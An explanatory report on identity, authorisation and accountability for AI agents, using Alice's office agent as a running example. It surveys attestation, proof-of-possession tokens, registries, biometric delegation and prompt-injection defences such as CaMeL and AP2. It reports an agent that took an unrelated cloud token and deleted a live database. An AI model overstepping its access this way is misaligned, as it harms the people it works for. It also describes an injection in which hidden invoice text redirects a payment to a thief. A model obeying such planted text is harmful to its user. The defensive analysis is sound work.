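Suppose Alice's office agent changes three times while it works on one request. At 10:00 the supplier of its model switches to a newer version. At 10:05 an administrator edits its prompt so that it no longer asks before sending files outside the company. At 10:10 it starts a sub-agent to look up the auditor's address. The sub-agent uses the same model and software but has a shorter prompt and runs as a separate process. Whether each change leaves Alice with the same agent depends on what the name identifies:

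| What the name identifies | 10:00, new model | 10:05, edited prompt | 10:10, sub-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Different | Same | Same |
| The software around the model | Same | Same | Same |
| The configuration (prompt, tools and permissions) | Same | Different | Different |
| The running instance | Same | Same | Different |
| The session (one conversation or job, with its own history) | Same | Same | Different |
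| The operator, Alice's company | Same | Same | Same |
| The user, Alice | Same | Same | Same |

Alice would probably say that she dealt with one agent all morning. An engineer investigating why a file went to last year's auditor would disagree, because the agent would have asked Alice first at 10:04 but not at 10:06. An administrator who wants to stop the sub-agent needs to know which instance it is, while a customer seeking compensation needs to know the company. A useful record of an action therefore includes several of these identities and the time.

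*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) separates the identity of the model, the configured agent and the running program from the authority an agent holds through a token. It finds most of the weaknesses in the configured agent, because the agent's prompt, tools and credentials can all change while the model stays the same.

One framework puts a hash of the model's parameters and the software version into the agent's identity document, so any change to the model invalidates the identity. The company would have to issue a new identity after the 10:00 update. But a company that rents its model over the internet never receives the parameters, so it cannot compute the hash itself.

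OAuth has a similar ambiguity, because specialists have not always been clear about whether a client ID refers to a piece of software or one instance of it. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that the OAuth group discussed the assumptions behind client IDs at the IETF's November 2026 meeting in San Francisco, in a joint session with WIMSE, a working group on identity for programs that run across several systems.

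If the client ID refers to the software, Alice can approve the office agent once and her approval covers every copy. But if one copy misbehaves, cancelling the client ID stops them all. If the client ID refers to the instance, the company can cut off a single copy, but it has to register every sub-agent, including those that run for only a few seconds, and Alice could not sensibly approve each one.

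Flanagan doubts that every service needs to know all this. Knowing the software's name is little help in deciding whether to allow a request, and a service can sometimes verify an agent's authority without learning who granted it.

### A key that stays with the instance

Suppose the company wants to trace each action to one running instance. The instance can generate a private key, which it keeps, and a public key, which it shares. It signs its messages with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check the signatures.

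Many agents have only an API key, which is a long password for a program, or a bearer token, which works for whoever presents it. The agent has to send the key or token to the services it calls. In *Back to the Future: Why Agentic AI Needs a Strong Identity Foundation*, a post for the US standards agency NIST, Fisher and Galluzzo (2026) warn that people often leave these keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs. Otsuka and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the software company Gravitee in which 45.6% of organisations ran agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treated agents as having their own identities.

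An agent never has to send its private key to anyone, but a thief may still get it by breaking into the agent's machine. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the thief can then run a malicious program and sign its output with the stolen key. A service that checks the signature will accept it because it is valid. The check shows that the sender has the key, but the service also needs to know that the sender is running the agent's code.

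An operator can cause a similar problem by copying an agent and its key. Otsuka and colleagues warn that one identity could then run as hundreds of instances, which could cast hundreds of votes in a system where agents vote or rate each other.

### Evidence about the software

Attestation connects a credential to the software that uses it. SPIFFE, an open framework for identifying running programs, does this through software called SPIRE. For the office agent, it would work like this:

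1. The company registers a name, such as "spiffe://example.com/office-agent", and describes the program that may use it. The description can include the account the program runs under and a hash of its software package.
2. When the agent starts, it asks a SPIRE program on the same machine for a credential.
3. SPIRE examines the agent's process and compares it with the description.
4. If they match, SPIRE issues a short-lived credential containing the name.
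5. The agent and the file service show each other their credentials and set up an encrypted connection.

A rogue program on the same machine would fail at step 3. But several copies of the office agent could match the same description, so the company would need another identifier to tell them apart.

The encrypted connection identifies the agent only to the system at the other end. If the agent reaches a database through a gateway, the database receives the gateway's credential. An IETF draft for AI agents therefore adds WIMSE proof tokens, which carry the agent's identity to the database. The agent uses its own key to sign each token together with the time and details of the request.

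The payments company Block uses SPIFFE, WIMSE and OAuth together in production, so the approach is practical for at least one large company. But Otsuka and colleagues noted in April 2026 that the security section of the IETF draft still read "TODO Security".

An intruder who controls the machine's operating system can defeat ordinary attestation by giving SPIRE false information about a process. A trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor that protects a program even from the machine's owner, offers stronger evidence because it can prove to others which code it is running. It does not prove that only one copy of the program exists, since a company can run the same code in many such environments.

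Attestation would also miss the administrator's edit at 10:05 if the agent loads its prompt from a database, because the hash of its software package would stay the same. The company could detect the edit by including the prompt in the hash, but it cannot do the same for every email and document the agent will read. In an attack like EchoLeak, the software and the configured prompt would both match their hashes while the model followed a stranger's instructions. Otsuka and colleagues describe such checks as authenticating the "container" of an identity and not its content.

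### Tokens that work only with the key

The office agent also needs an access token. A standard called DPoP, short for "demonstrating proof of possession", ties the token to the agent's key:

1. The agent proves to the authorisation server that it has a private key and asks for a token.
2. The server issues a token tied to the matching public key.
3. For each request, the agent signs a short proof that includes the address it is calling and the time.
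4. The file service checks the token and the proof, and confirms that both belong to the same key.

Someone who finds the token in a log cannot use it without the key. But an attacker who breaks into the agent's machine may be able to steal both. Hardware that does not release the key can prevent that, although an intruder who controls the agent can still make it sign requests.

An attacker can use prompt injection without breaking into the machine. The agent reads the attacker's text, makes the request the attacker wants and signs the proof itself. The proof correctly shows that the request came from this instance of the agent, so the service has no reason to reject it.

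The credentials don't show whether the agent has started working for someone else, so a person or a separate monitoring system has to detect the attack. The authorisation server can then use another standard, CAEP, to tell services immediately that it has withdrawn the agent's access.

### A registry entry and a responsible person

A valid credential for "office-agent" means little to an outsider who doesn't know what that name refers to. A registry can connect the name to an operator, a public key, a set of permissions and a person who answers for the agent. It can also record when the operator retired the agent, so that services stop accepting it.

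Whoever writes an agent's entry can lie in it. Under Google's Agent2Agent protocol, for example, an agent publishes an "Agent Card" listing its name, address and skills. The publisher may sign the card, which lets others check who published it and whether anyone has changed it. But nobody else has to confirm the contents, so a fraudster can publish a correctly signed card for a fake hotel-booking agent.

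Companies also have trouble keeping registries complete. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million non-human identities in companies, where there were 144 for every human identity. In the Gravitee survey, organisations reported 82% confidence in their ability to govern agents, but on average they monitored or secured only 47.1% of their deployed agents.

Stricter rules could make registries less complete. Otsuka and colleagues argue that if a company blocks every unregistered agent, some employees will move their agents to services the company cannot see. This is plausible, but they give no measurement of how often it happens.

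The registry also has to list the right person. The listed owner may have left the company or never agreed to take responsibility. An agent that runs on an employee's computer under that employee's account may have no entry. Fisher and Galluzzo recommend giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, tied to the identity of the person or system that operates it.

A company can require its own agents to have identities bound to them, but a shop has no such control over the agents its customers use. If customers give agents their passwords, the shop may not know it is dealing with software. The FIDO Alliance, which develops login standards, is considering agent credentials tied to users, but Fisher and Galluzzo describe this work as at an early stage.

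### IDs, delegation tokens and company directories

Several proposals combine these links into a single system. They differ mainly in whether they focus on the instance, the software or the person, and none of them prevents prompt injection.

Before their work on agent infrastructure, Chan and colleagues proposed in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) that each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, be given an ID. People dealing with the system could use the ID to look up information about it. The paper offers a conceptual framework but no tested system. Lin and colleagues credit it with pioneering the idea and setting criteria for making IDs accessible and verifiable. Their main criticism of this line of work is that it can identify a valid agent without cryptographically tying the agent's actions to a person who is liable for them.

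*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South and colleagues, 2025) extends OAuth and the related login standard OpenID Connect. Lin and colleagues describe its "Agent-ID Token" as containing a unique identifier, a list of the agent's capabilities and details of the delegation. The design has the practical advantage that it builds on systems companies already use, but its effect on real misuse remains unmeasured. Lin and colleagues also object that it relies on central identity providers and on keys that a thief could use.

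Company directories are closer to everyday use. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, for example, provides the blueprints and agent tokens in Microsoft's on-behalf-of flow. It helps only with agents that a company has enrolled and services that read Microsoft's identity fields. The company also depends on the directory's operator to issue and cancel identities correctly.

Otsuka and colleagues reviewed products from other vendors and found that none covered everything from registering an agent to accounting for its behaviour. The products also use incompatible credentials and represent delegation differently, so one company's systems may not recognise an agent that has a well-kept entry in another company's directory.

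### Proving which program ran

Binding Agent ID tries to solve the stolen-key problem by making the program part of the identity. An agent's ID combines a cryptographic commitment to the program's code, which works much like a hash, with a hash of its configuration, its user's ID and a readable name. The user registers this ID on a blockchain, a shared ledger that others can check.

When the agent deals with a service, it supplies a zero-knowledge proof. This kind of proof shows that a computation ran correctly without revealing its private inputs. The proof covers:

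- **The user's face.** A neural network turns an image from the camera into a vector, v, of 128 numbers. The proof shows that this vector is similar enough to the stored one: (v · v_stored) / (‖v‖ ‖v_stored‖) ≥ τ, where τ is the chosen threshold.
- **The configuration.** The proof shows that its hash matches the one on the blockchain.
- **Each step of the job.** The proof shows that the registered program handled the model's reply correctly and that the reply came from the expected server. It also verifies the proof of the previous step, so nobody can remove or reorder steps unnoticed.

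Someone who stole an ordinary signing key and ran different code would be unable to produce this proof.

The main practical drawback is how long the proofs take to generate. On an Apple M1 computer, the face comparison ran in 9 milliseconds but took 15 seconds to prove. Proving the configuration took 31 seconds, and each of three steps took another 38 to 40. Checking the proof took only 43 milliseconds after the first step and 93 after the third. The proof grew by about 250 kilobytes a step. If those rates continued, a job with 100 steps would need more than an hour of proving and produce a proof of about 25 megabytes.

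These tests measured cost and speed but not resistance to attacks. The face proof shows only that two vectors are similar, so the device still has to ensure that one of them came from a live face. The ID also doesn't cover a model that runs on its supplier's servers, so the ID would stay the same after the 10:00 update.

Lin and colleagues say that checking the user's face prevents "command injection attacks". The check can stop a stranger from operating the agent, but it can't stop a stranger from writing an email that the agent later reads. If the model responded to that email by asking the program to send out the customers' bank details, the proof would still show that the right program had carried out a genuine reply from the right server.

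### Binding a delegation to a face

Benjamin, Jain and Nandakumar (2026), in *Binding Biometrics with AI Agent Identifiers for Delegation of Authority*, focus on the person who delegates. In their system, BIND, Alice approves a particular agent and scope with a scan of her face. The system encrypts the agent's ID and the scope, then encodes them as a string of bits, A, with enough redundancy to correct errors. It turns the scan into another string, b, and combines the two:

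S = b ⊕ A

The symbol ⊕ means XOR, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. Applying the same string twice cancels it out, so anyone with b could recover A from S, but S alone is not supposed to reveal A or b.

The system needs error correction because no two scans of a face are identical. Suppose A is 1011 and Alice's scan gives 0110, so S is 1101. Her identity provider combines S with an earlier scan it has on file, 0111, and gets 1010, which differs from A in one bit. The error-correcting code repairs that bit and recovers 1011. In the real system, the strings have thousands of bits, and the preferred setting can correct errors in about 14% of the bits. Another person's face should produce too many errors to correct.

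The agent carries S, Alice's encrypted user ID and a hash. To act, it gives all three to the identity provider, which recovers the encrypted agent ID and scope. The hash confirms whether the recovery worked. The identity provider then passes the encrypted agent ID and scope to a token service, which decrypts them and issues credentials for the job. The identity provider keeps a record of the user, and the token service keeps a record of the agent and scope, so an investigator can combine the two records to trace an action to Alice.

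In the best result, the system accepted 96% of genuine matches and no false ones, using 1,024-bit agent tokens and CFP-FF, a dataset of frontal face images. With the same face-recognition model and settings, it accepted 89% of genuine matches on another dataset, again with no false ones. Tokens of 4,096 bits can hold more detail about the task, but the share of genuine matches accepted fell to between 75.5% and 84.8% across three datasets. Users whose genuine matches were rejected would have to scan again or approve the task another way.

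BIND gives stronger evidence that Alice took part in the delegation than a name in a registry does. But the agent that presents the token still needs a key or some other way to prove that it is the agent Alice approved. The sub-agent that started at 10:10 would also have to return to Alice for another scan. Benjamin and colleagues suggest requiring this only for critical tasks.

The basic design leaves the identity provider's copy of Alice's face data unencrypted, though the provider can add protection. Benjamin and colleagues leave a full security analysis to future work, so their results show that the matching can work but don't establish that the whole system can withstand attackers.

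### NIST's agent identity project

NIST is considering a project to show how companies can apply existing identity standards to agents. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) described the plan in a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and invited comments from 5 February to 2 April. They asked whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for one task, and whether companies should tie it to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries. They also asked how to issue, update and revoke keys, and how to connect an agent's identity to the person who approves its actions.

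The standards under consideration include OAuth, OpenID Connect, the Model Context Protocol, SPIFFE and SCIM. Companies use SCIM to create, update and remove accounts across systems. It could help them remove a retired agent's identity everywhere, but it does not authenticate the agent or determine what the agent may do.

The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to the Identiverse conference session description *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. Fisher and Galluzzo drew on these comments in their 27 August post, arguing that companies should use existing protections while standards for agents develop. NIST published a second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), on 27 October.

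NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) runs the project. Its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, uses "SI", for "super intelligence", in place of "AI". The NCCoE has published a summary of the comments and now accepts feedback on a rolling basis. It plans to produce a practice guide with working examples built from commercial products.

The initial project would cover agents inside companies, where one organisation can control both the agents and many of the systems they use. These agents could include office assistants, security agents and agents that develop software. Booth and colleagues exclude outside agents from untrusted sources for now, though they may address public-facing and personal agents later. The first guide could therefore help Alice's company identify its office agent, but it would not tell a hotel how to identify an unfamiliar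 booking agent that claims to represent her.

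## Can a valid credential show that the principal wanted the action?

Even if a hotel could identify an unfamiliar booking agent and confirm that it may act for Alice, the hotel would still have only the agent's word that she wanted this particular room, because she authorised the agent before it chose what to do.

A valid token is some evidence of what the principal wanted. If Alice approved a ten-minute token for paying invoices, she probably wants an invoice paid. A narrower grant allows fewer actions she doesn't want, but it usually still allows some, and an attacker can exploit these.

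Suppose Alice asks the office agent to pay a printing firm's $400 invoice. The agent has its own verified identity and a token that names both Alice and the agent, works only at the company's payment service, and permits payments of up to $500. The invoice gives the firm's bank account, which ends in 17, but someone has added white text on the white page saying that the firm has changed banks and its new account ends in 88. The agent reads both account numbers and pays the one ending in 88, which belongs to a thief. The payment service accepts the payment because the token is genuine, its scope is right and the amount is below the limit, and the service's log records the transaction accurately.

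### Keeping the invoice out of the plan

In 2025, Google DeepMind published CaMeL, a design that keeps untrusted text from choosing an agent's actions. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it divides the work between two models. A planning model sees Alice's request but none of the documents, and writes a short program. A quarantined model reads the documents but has no tools, so it can only return values. Ordinary software, the interpreter, runs the program and makes the tool calls. For Alice's request, the program might be:

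```python
invoice = read_file("invoice.pdf")
account = quarantined_model("Find the account to pay", invoice)
amount = quarantined_model("Find the amount due", invoice)
send_money(account, amount)
```

The planning model writes these lines before anything opens the invoice. If the hidden text contained an instruction to email the payroll to a stranger, the agent wouldn't do it, because no line of the program sends email. But the hidden text can still change the value of "account" from 17 to 88. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) likewise argues that any defence that checks only which tools an agent uses and in what order can still let an expected payment go to the wrong account.

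CaMeL therefore also labels data. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it, and anything computed from that value inherits the record. Before each tool call, a policy inspects the labels and allows or refuses the call. Nikolaou and colleagues give this rule for payments:

AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

"AG" means "at every point in every possible run", and a value is tainted if it derives from an untrusted source. The rule forbids any payment whose recipient or amount came from such a source. It would block the payment to 88, but it would also block a legitimate payment to 17, because that number comes from the invoice too. To pay the firm, the company could have the program look up the account in a trusted directory of suppliers' accounts. The company would also have to relax the rule for the amount, which only the invoice contains.

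CaMeL checks its policies at each call, so a plan can fail halfway through. CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL, checks the plan before it runs. It translates the plan into a finite set of states and searches them for a path that breaks a rule. It sends a description of any such path to the planning model, which tries to repair the plan. The translation handles loops conservatively, so CaMeLoT can reject some safe plans.

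### The cost of separating plans from data

CaMeL's original evaluation used AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results as much better security than earlier defences, with a comparatively modest drop in completed tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that two injections succeeded. In one, a document specified whom the agent should pay, a kind of attack that CaMeL's designers had excluded from those they meant to stop, and the other was a quirk of the scoring.

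Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each. With GPT-5.2, it completed 32 of the 48 runs with the policy checks off and 18 with them on. The margins of error are wide with only 16 tasks, but a second model showed a similar fall, from 34 to 18. Most of CaMeL's reduction in task completion in these tests therefore came from the policies, the part that would protect Alice's payment.

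Their own agent, Randori, completed 36 of 48 runs on GPT-5.2 with its checks always on. It runs in a small programming language whose information-flow guarantees they proved in the proof checker Lean. Randori can do more because its planning model may "endorse" a particular untrusted value, declaring before it reads any outside data that the program can use that value where the rules demand a trusted one. Across three models, attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it specified, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. This is almost exactly what happened with Alice's invoice. The agent cannot do such a task without endorsement, but endorsement also makes the attack possible. Garby and colleagues regard such cases as a limit of every defence that works by tracking where data came from.

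Planning alone defeats an attack that needs an action outside the plan. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed an action that would never appear in a plan for the user's task. In the other 47, the plan already contained what the attacker needed, just as Alice's plan includes a payment. Planning can also fail to fix the actions in advance. When asked to follow a file's instructions precisely, one planning model wrote a program with a branch for every tool the file might mention, so the file's contents still determined the actions.

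The separation can also fail between agents that each use CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up an agent that collected job applicants' details from a database agent and pasted a summary into its instructions to a messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole message as its user's words, so text planted in the database reached its planning model, which added a step that emailed the details to an outsider. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels. In tests with five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL.

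On 112 professional tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two. The drop in success rate may therefore shrink as models improve. But these tests used no policies on the contents of tool calls, so the guarantee they support would not cover a changed payee. *ToolFence* (2026) also found CaMeL significantly slower than defences that filter text or adjust the prompt.

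Other systems try to tell good values from bad ones without treating the whole invoice as untrusted. *TraceGrant* (2026) tested a payment much like Alice's. When the invoice was clean, the system traced the recipient and amount to invoice data it had accepted as evidence and allowed the payment. When injected text led the agent to propose a different recipient and amount, the system found no such evidence and blocked the call. *NOMOS* (2026) turns written policies into checks on tool calls. A similar attack led the agent to try to send $50, but the check blocked the payment because the agent had not consulted the transaction history. A payment to someone already in that history passes, even if its memo line contains private data.

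All these designs rely on whoever wrote the policy to know what a payment may safely depend on and to label each source correctly. If the company marks its supplier directory as trusted but lets any employee edit it, an attacker can change the account there.

### Authority for one exact payment

The company could instead write the account number into the grant. Rich Authorization Requests, an extension of OAuth, let a client ask for specific, structured permissions in place of a broad scope. For Alice's invoice, the request might contain:

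```json
{
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "invoice_payment",
    "payee_account": "ending in 17",
    "amount": "400.00",
    "currency": "USD"
  }]
}
```

If the payment service enforces these details, the agent cannot use the token to pay account 88. But someone has to enter the account number before the token is issued. If the agent does so after reading the invoice, it will request authority to pay account 88, and the authorisation server may issue a token for exactly that payment. The attack fails only if the account number comes from Alice, the accounting system or some other source that the invoice cannot influence.

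The restriction also has to survive until the payment. Zhou and Zhang express this as a condition:

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

P is the policy Alice approved, M(P) is the credentials and checks that implement it, and E(M(P)) is everything those controls let the agent do. The function α translates these effects into the policy's terms, and ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects the policy permits. If Alice's policy allows payments only to account 17 but the token grants only the general permission "may send payments", a payment to account 88 is in α(E(M(P))) but not in ⟦P⟧. The payment service can therefore validate the token correctly and still make a payment that Alice's policy doesn't permit.

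In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) describe a protocol from their company, ChainIT, that ties approval to a hash of the whole transaction, including the payee, destination and amount, so an agent cannot use an approval for 17 to pay 88. After approval, the agent needs a single-use credential for that transaction. An agent may make routine payments alone within set limits, but a new payee requires a person's approval. In SC Media, Kale proposes a simpler method, in which each tool compares what it is about to do with a signed hash of the user's request combined with the operation that request calls for. If Alice asked an agent for a summary, this would stop it from resetting a password. It would not help with her invoice unless the operation included the payee, because she asked for a payment and the agent is making one.

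Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies the idea to shopping. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* uses signed statements called mandates: a checkout mandate covers what the agent buys, and a payment mandate covers how it pays. An "open" mandate sets limits for purchases the agent has yet to choose, while a "closed" mandate covers one finished transaction. When Alice is away, they work together like this:

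1. The agent drafts open mandates with constraints, such as a budget and a list of allowed payees.
2. A "trusted surface", an interface that uses no language model, shows them to Alice, and she signs them. They include the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them.
3. The agent assembles a purchase, and the merchant signs the checkout.
4. The agent signs closed mandates for that checkout.
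5. The merchant checks the purchase against Alice's constraints, and the provider of her payment card checks the payment. Both must do this with ordinary code.

If Alice is present, she can see the finished checkout and sign the closed mandates herself.

If the printing firm sold through AP2 and Alice's mandate allowed payments only to the firm, a payment to the thief would fail at the last step. But the signatures cover the purchase and not the reasoning that led to it, as Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) point out in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*. A false statement in a product description can persuade an agent to choose a more expensive item within Alice's budget, and every signature will still be valid. According to AP2's own security document, "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible", so the protocol relies on constraints to limit the damage. Those constraints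 work only if somebody fills them in. Louck and colleagues found that AP2's sample agent for purchases with a human present had no constraints, and that the software treated an empty list as having no violations.

Exact grants suit payments whose details Alice knows in advance. If she asks for the cheapest suitable hotel, she cannot name the payee, so she has to sign a broader grant and leave the choice to the agent. Whoever writes the constraints has to predict which details an attacker might change.

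### Asking Alice

The payment service could hold the payment and ask Alice to confirm the account ending in 88. This would stop the theft if she noticed that the number was wrong. But she probably does not know the firm's account number, and if the agent asks her to confirm everything it does, she may stop reading the requests.

Fisher and Galluzzo, writing for NIST, warn that people learn to click "allow" by reflex when agents ask for approval too often. They compare this consent fatigue to an attack in which criminals send a victim repeated login requests until the victim approves one. An approval given by reflex provides little accountability, even though the record shows that a person agreed.

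The best measurements come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for harmless actions, so this figure alone does not show carelessness. But Anthropic had a research firm hire 1,053 professional testers and replace one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands overall, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was justifying a change to its own product, and the testers were not risking their own work, so people may be more careful elsewhere. But a changed account number is much harder to spot than an obviously dangerous command.

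Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, so people seem to pay more attention when they can judge a whole job. But plan approval would not have protected Alice's payment, because "Read the invoice and pay the account it gives" is a reasonable plan, and the attack is in a detail she would see only later.

Smaller studies suggest why prompts fail. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) studied 16 people and found that only three read consent prompts carefully, while 13 used "Always Allow" to get rid of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent proceed without asking. In 31, the prompt did not make clear what the user was approving, for example because it showed a command but not its effect on the files.

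Writing rules in advance might reduce the number of prompts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested such rules with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Some participants approved each action, some relied on automated review, and some wrote standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. The rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving each action, and 14.5 points less than automated review.

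The rule-writers mostly put the decision off by choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and participants approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through. Yan's result gives designers reason to doubt that users will write a good policy when given a simple form. However, eighteen actions are too few to test how people behave after months of prompts.

An approval screen can still be useful if it appears rarely and tells people something they can judge. *Options, Not Clicks* reused earlier consent within set boundaries, which let 41.9% of tool calls proceed without a new prompt. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) recommends restating what the user asked for, tying the approval to the exact action, and explaining what the action will complete, because a step that is harmless on its own can complete something the user forbade. Alice would have a much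 better chance of spotting a problem if the screen said "You asked to pay the printing firm. This is not the account you paid in March" instead of showing only an account number. The system can show this warning only if it keeps a record of past payments and checks it.

### Checking again while the agent works

An approval can also become out of date. Between Alice's request and the payment, she may cancel the order, or a colleague may pay the same invoice. Zhou and Zhang argue that a valid credential cannot show whether an action is still authorised, because that depends on what has happened since. A payment service that rechecks the order just before sending the money would catch both changes. It would catch the changed payee only if it also compared the account with an independent record.

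Rechecking is harder when the agent's authority grows during the job. Suppose the printing firm publishes its invoices on a website, and Alice authorises the agent to open the account it needs to download one. The website returns a key that can download invoices but can also place new orders in the company's name. Nothing in the request to open the account showed that the agent would gain this power.

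Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, argue that permission to acquire something and permission to use it need separate decisions. In their example, an agent is allowed to spend $20 on an isolated, read-only computer in the cloud. The order, price and receipt are correct, but the provider supplies an administrator's credential with access to outside networks. A spending limit also wouldn't stop an agent from signing up for four free services when it is allowed only one. A refund doesn't remove the authority either, since the agent can keep the credential.

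In this design, whatever the agent acquires goes first into quarantine, where the agent cannot use it. A separate program queries the provider to find out what the new resource can actually do, and compares this with the limits of the task, taking into account everything else the agent holds. If the resource is acceptable, the agent receives a handle to it, while a broker keeps the real credential and checks every use. For the printing firm's website, the broker could let the agent download invoices but block it from placing new orders.

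The design accepted all 20 safe test sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In another test with real software containers, both safe cases finished and none of the 16 unsafe cases started a container without authorisation. The researchers wrote these cases, so the results show that the design does what they intended, but not how well it would work with unfamiliar services. The design also needs every acquisition and use of a resource to pass through the broker, and providers to report accurately what their resources can do. If that information is missing or unclear, the resource stays in quarantine and the agent may be unable to finish its task. The policy writer also has to describe acceptable combinations of powers before knowing what the agent will find.

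### Does identity come first?

Fisher and Galluzzo hold that secure agents will be built on existing standards for identity and access. They have a good case, since every control that could protect Alice's payment depends on identifying someone. A mandate is worthless unless the merchant can verify that Alice signed it, and so is an approval if a stranger can answer the prompt as Alice. The agent Ash failed in a similar way when it accepted orders from someone using its owner's name. Withdrawing one agent's access also requires knowing which agent it is.

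The opposing view is that this work, however well done, leaves open the dangerous question of whether the principal wanted the action. Reyzelman (2026) writes in *Intent, Not Identity* that the identity layer being built for agents will reveal "who's knocking" but not "whether to open the door". A reader of Fisher and Galluzzo's post objected similarly that permissions limit what an agent can access but not what it does with that access. Alice's invoice supports both objections, because the agent's identity was correct from the start and a stronger credential would have changed nothing. Reliably catching the changed payee requires comparing it with something the invoice could not alter, such as a supplier directory, an account named in the grant, or a record of earlier payments.

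Kale concludes that companies need both kinds of control, and nothing in the evidence contradicts this. None of these studies tested the claim that identity distracts from intent, because none measured how companies spend their time and money. Which control to fix first depends on the company. If its agents share a partner's login, the company cannot tell whose requests the agents are serving. If its agents already have their own identities and pay invoices that arrive by email, the company has more to gain from a list of supplier accounts that the agents cannot edit. That list would block the payment to 88 even if the office agent were still using Alice's password, but the log would record Alice as the person who tried to pay the thief.

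## Who answers for an action when the record names the wrong actor?

Alice could be fired over a log entry that names her as the person who tried to pay the thief, and she may have no way to disprove it if the agent has her password. Records can also attribute a person's action to an agent, attribute one agent's action to another, or identify an agent whose operator nobody can find.

### Four kinds of misattribution

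An agent's action is easy to mistake for a person's when the agent runs on that person's computer under their account. Fisher and Galluzzo note that many developers prefer to run agents this way. If the agent deletes a folder, the computer records the deletion as the developer's.

A token can also hide the fact that an agent made a request. In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, a small company that makes car-rental software, ran into a credential problem while working on a test system. While looking for a workaround, the agent found a cloud-service token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume holding the live database (Brinsa, 2026, *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*). If such a token works for anyone who has it, the provider can't tell from the token alone whether an employee or an agent made the request.

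The opposite error, blaming an agent for a person's act, is common on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on The Shamblog, the software maintainer Scott Shambaugh reports that researchers at Tsinghua University estimated that people posing as bots produced 54% of its activity. It is unclear how many of them wrote the posts themselves and how many told an agent what to post. Companies can also benefit when an agent is blamed for a person's act. Brinsa argues that calling an agent "rogue" does not explain how it acquired the power to cause harm. At PocketOS, for example, somebody had left a powerful token where the agent could read it.

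When two agents share a key, one agent's action can be recorded as the other's. Suppose the office agent and an invoice agent both use an API key registered to "office-agent", and the invoice agent deletes a supplier's records. The deletion is logged under "office-agent", so an administrator switches off the office agent, and the invoice agent goes on deleting records.

A record can also name the right agent without identifying the person responsible for it. In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun published a personal attack on Shambaugh, and for six days nobody admitted to running it.

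### A disputed payment

Non-repudiation is the ability to prove who did something, so that they cannot credibly deny it. Fisher and Galluzzo list financial transactions and the sharing of health information among the activities that depend on it. A login is evidence against Alice only if nobody else can log in as her. Once an agent has her password, she can deny her own payments, and the bank can hold her responsible for payments the agent made.

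Suppose Alice disputes the $400 payment to the account ending in 88. The log would contain one of these names:

| What happened | If the agent uses Alice's password | If the agent has its own identity |
|---|---|---|
| Alice made the payment herself. | Alice | Alice |
| Alice told the agent to pay that account. | Alice | Agent for Alice |
| Hidden text in the invoice led the agent to pay it. | Alice | Agent for Alice |
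| A thief logged in with Alice's password. | Alice | Alice |

If Alice and her agent share a password, the log is the same whether Alice made a payment, a thief made it with her password, or the agent made it on instructions from either of them. If the agent has a separate identity, the log shows whether the payment came through the agent, but not whose instructions it was following. A thief with Alice's password would still appear as Alice, though the agent would no longer hold a copy that could be stolen.

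To settle the rest of the dispute, the bank needs to know what Alice asked for and what she allowed. In the payment protocol that Blackburn and colleagues propose, a permanent record of each grant shows who gave the agent its authority, for what purpose, for which payees, up to what amount and for how long. If Alice's grant covered only the printing firm's account, the record would show that the payment was outside the grant. The bank and the company could then argue about why the payment went through instead of whether Alice was lying. But this description comes from the company that designed the protocol, and it does not show that a bank or court would accept the record.

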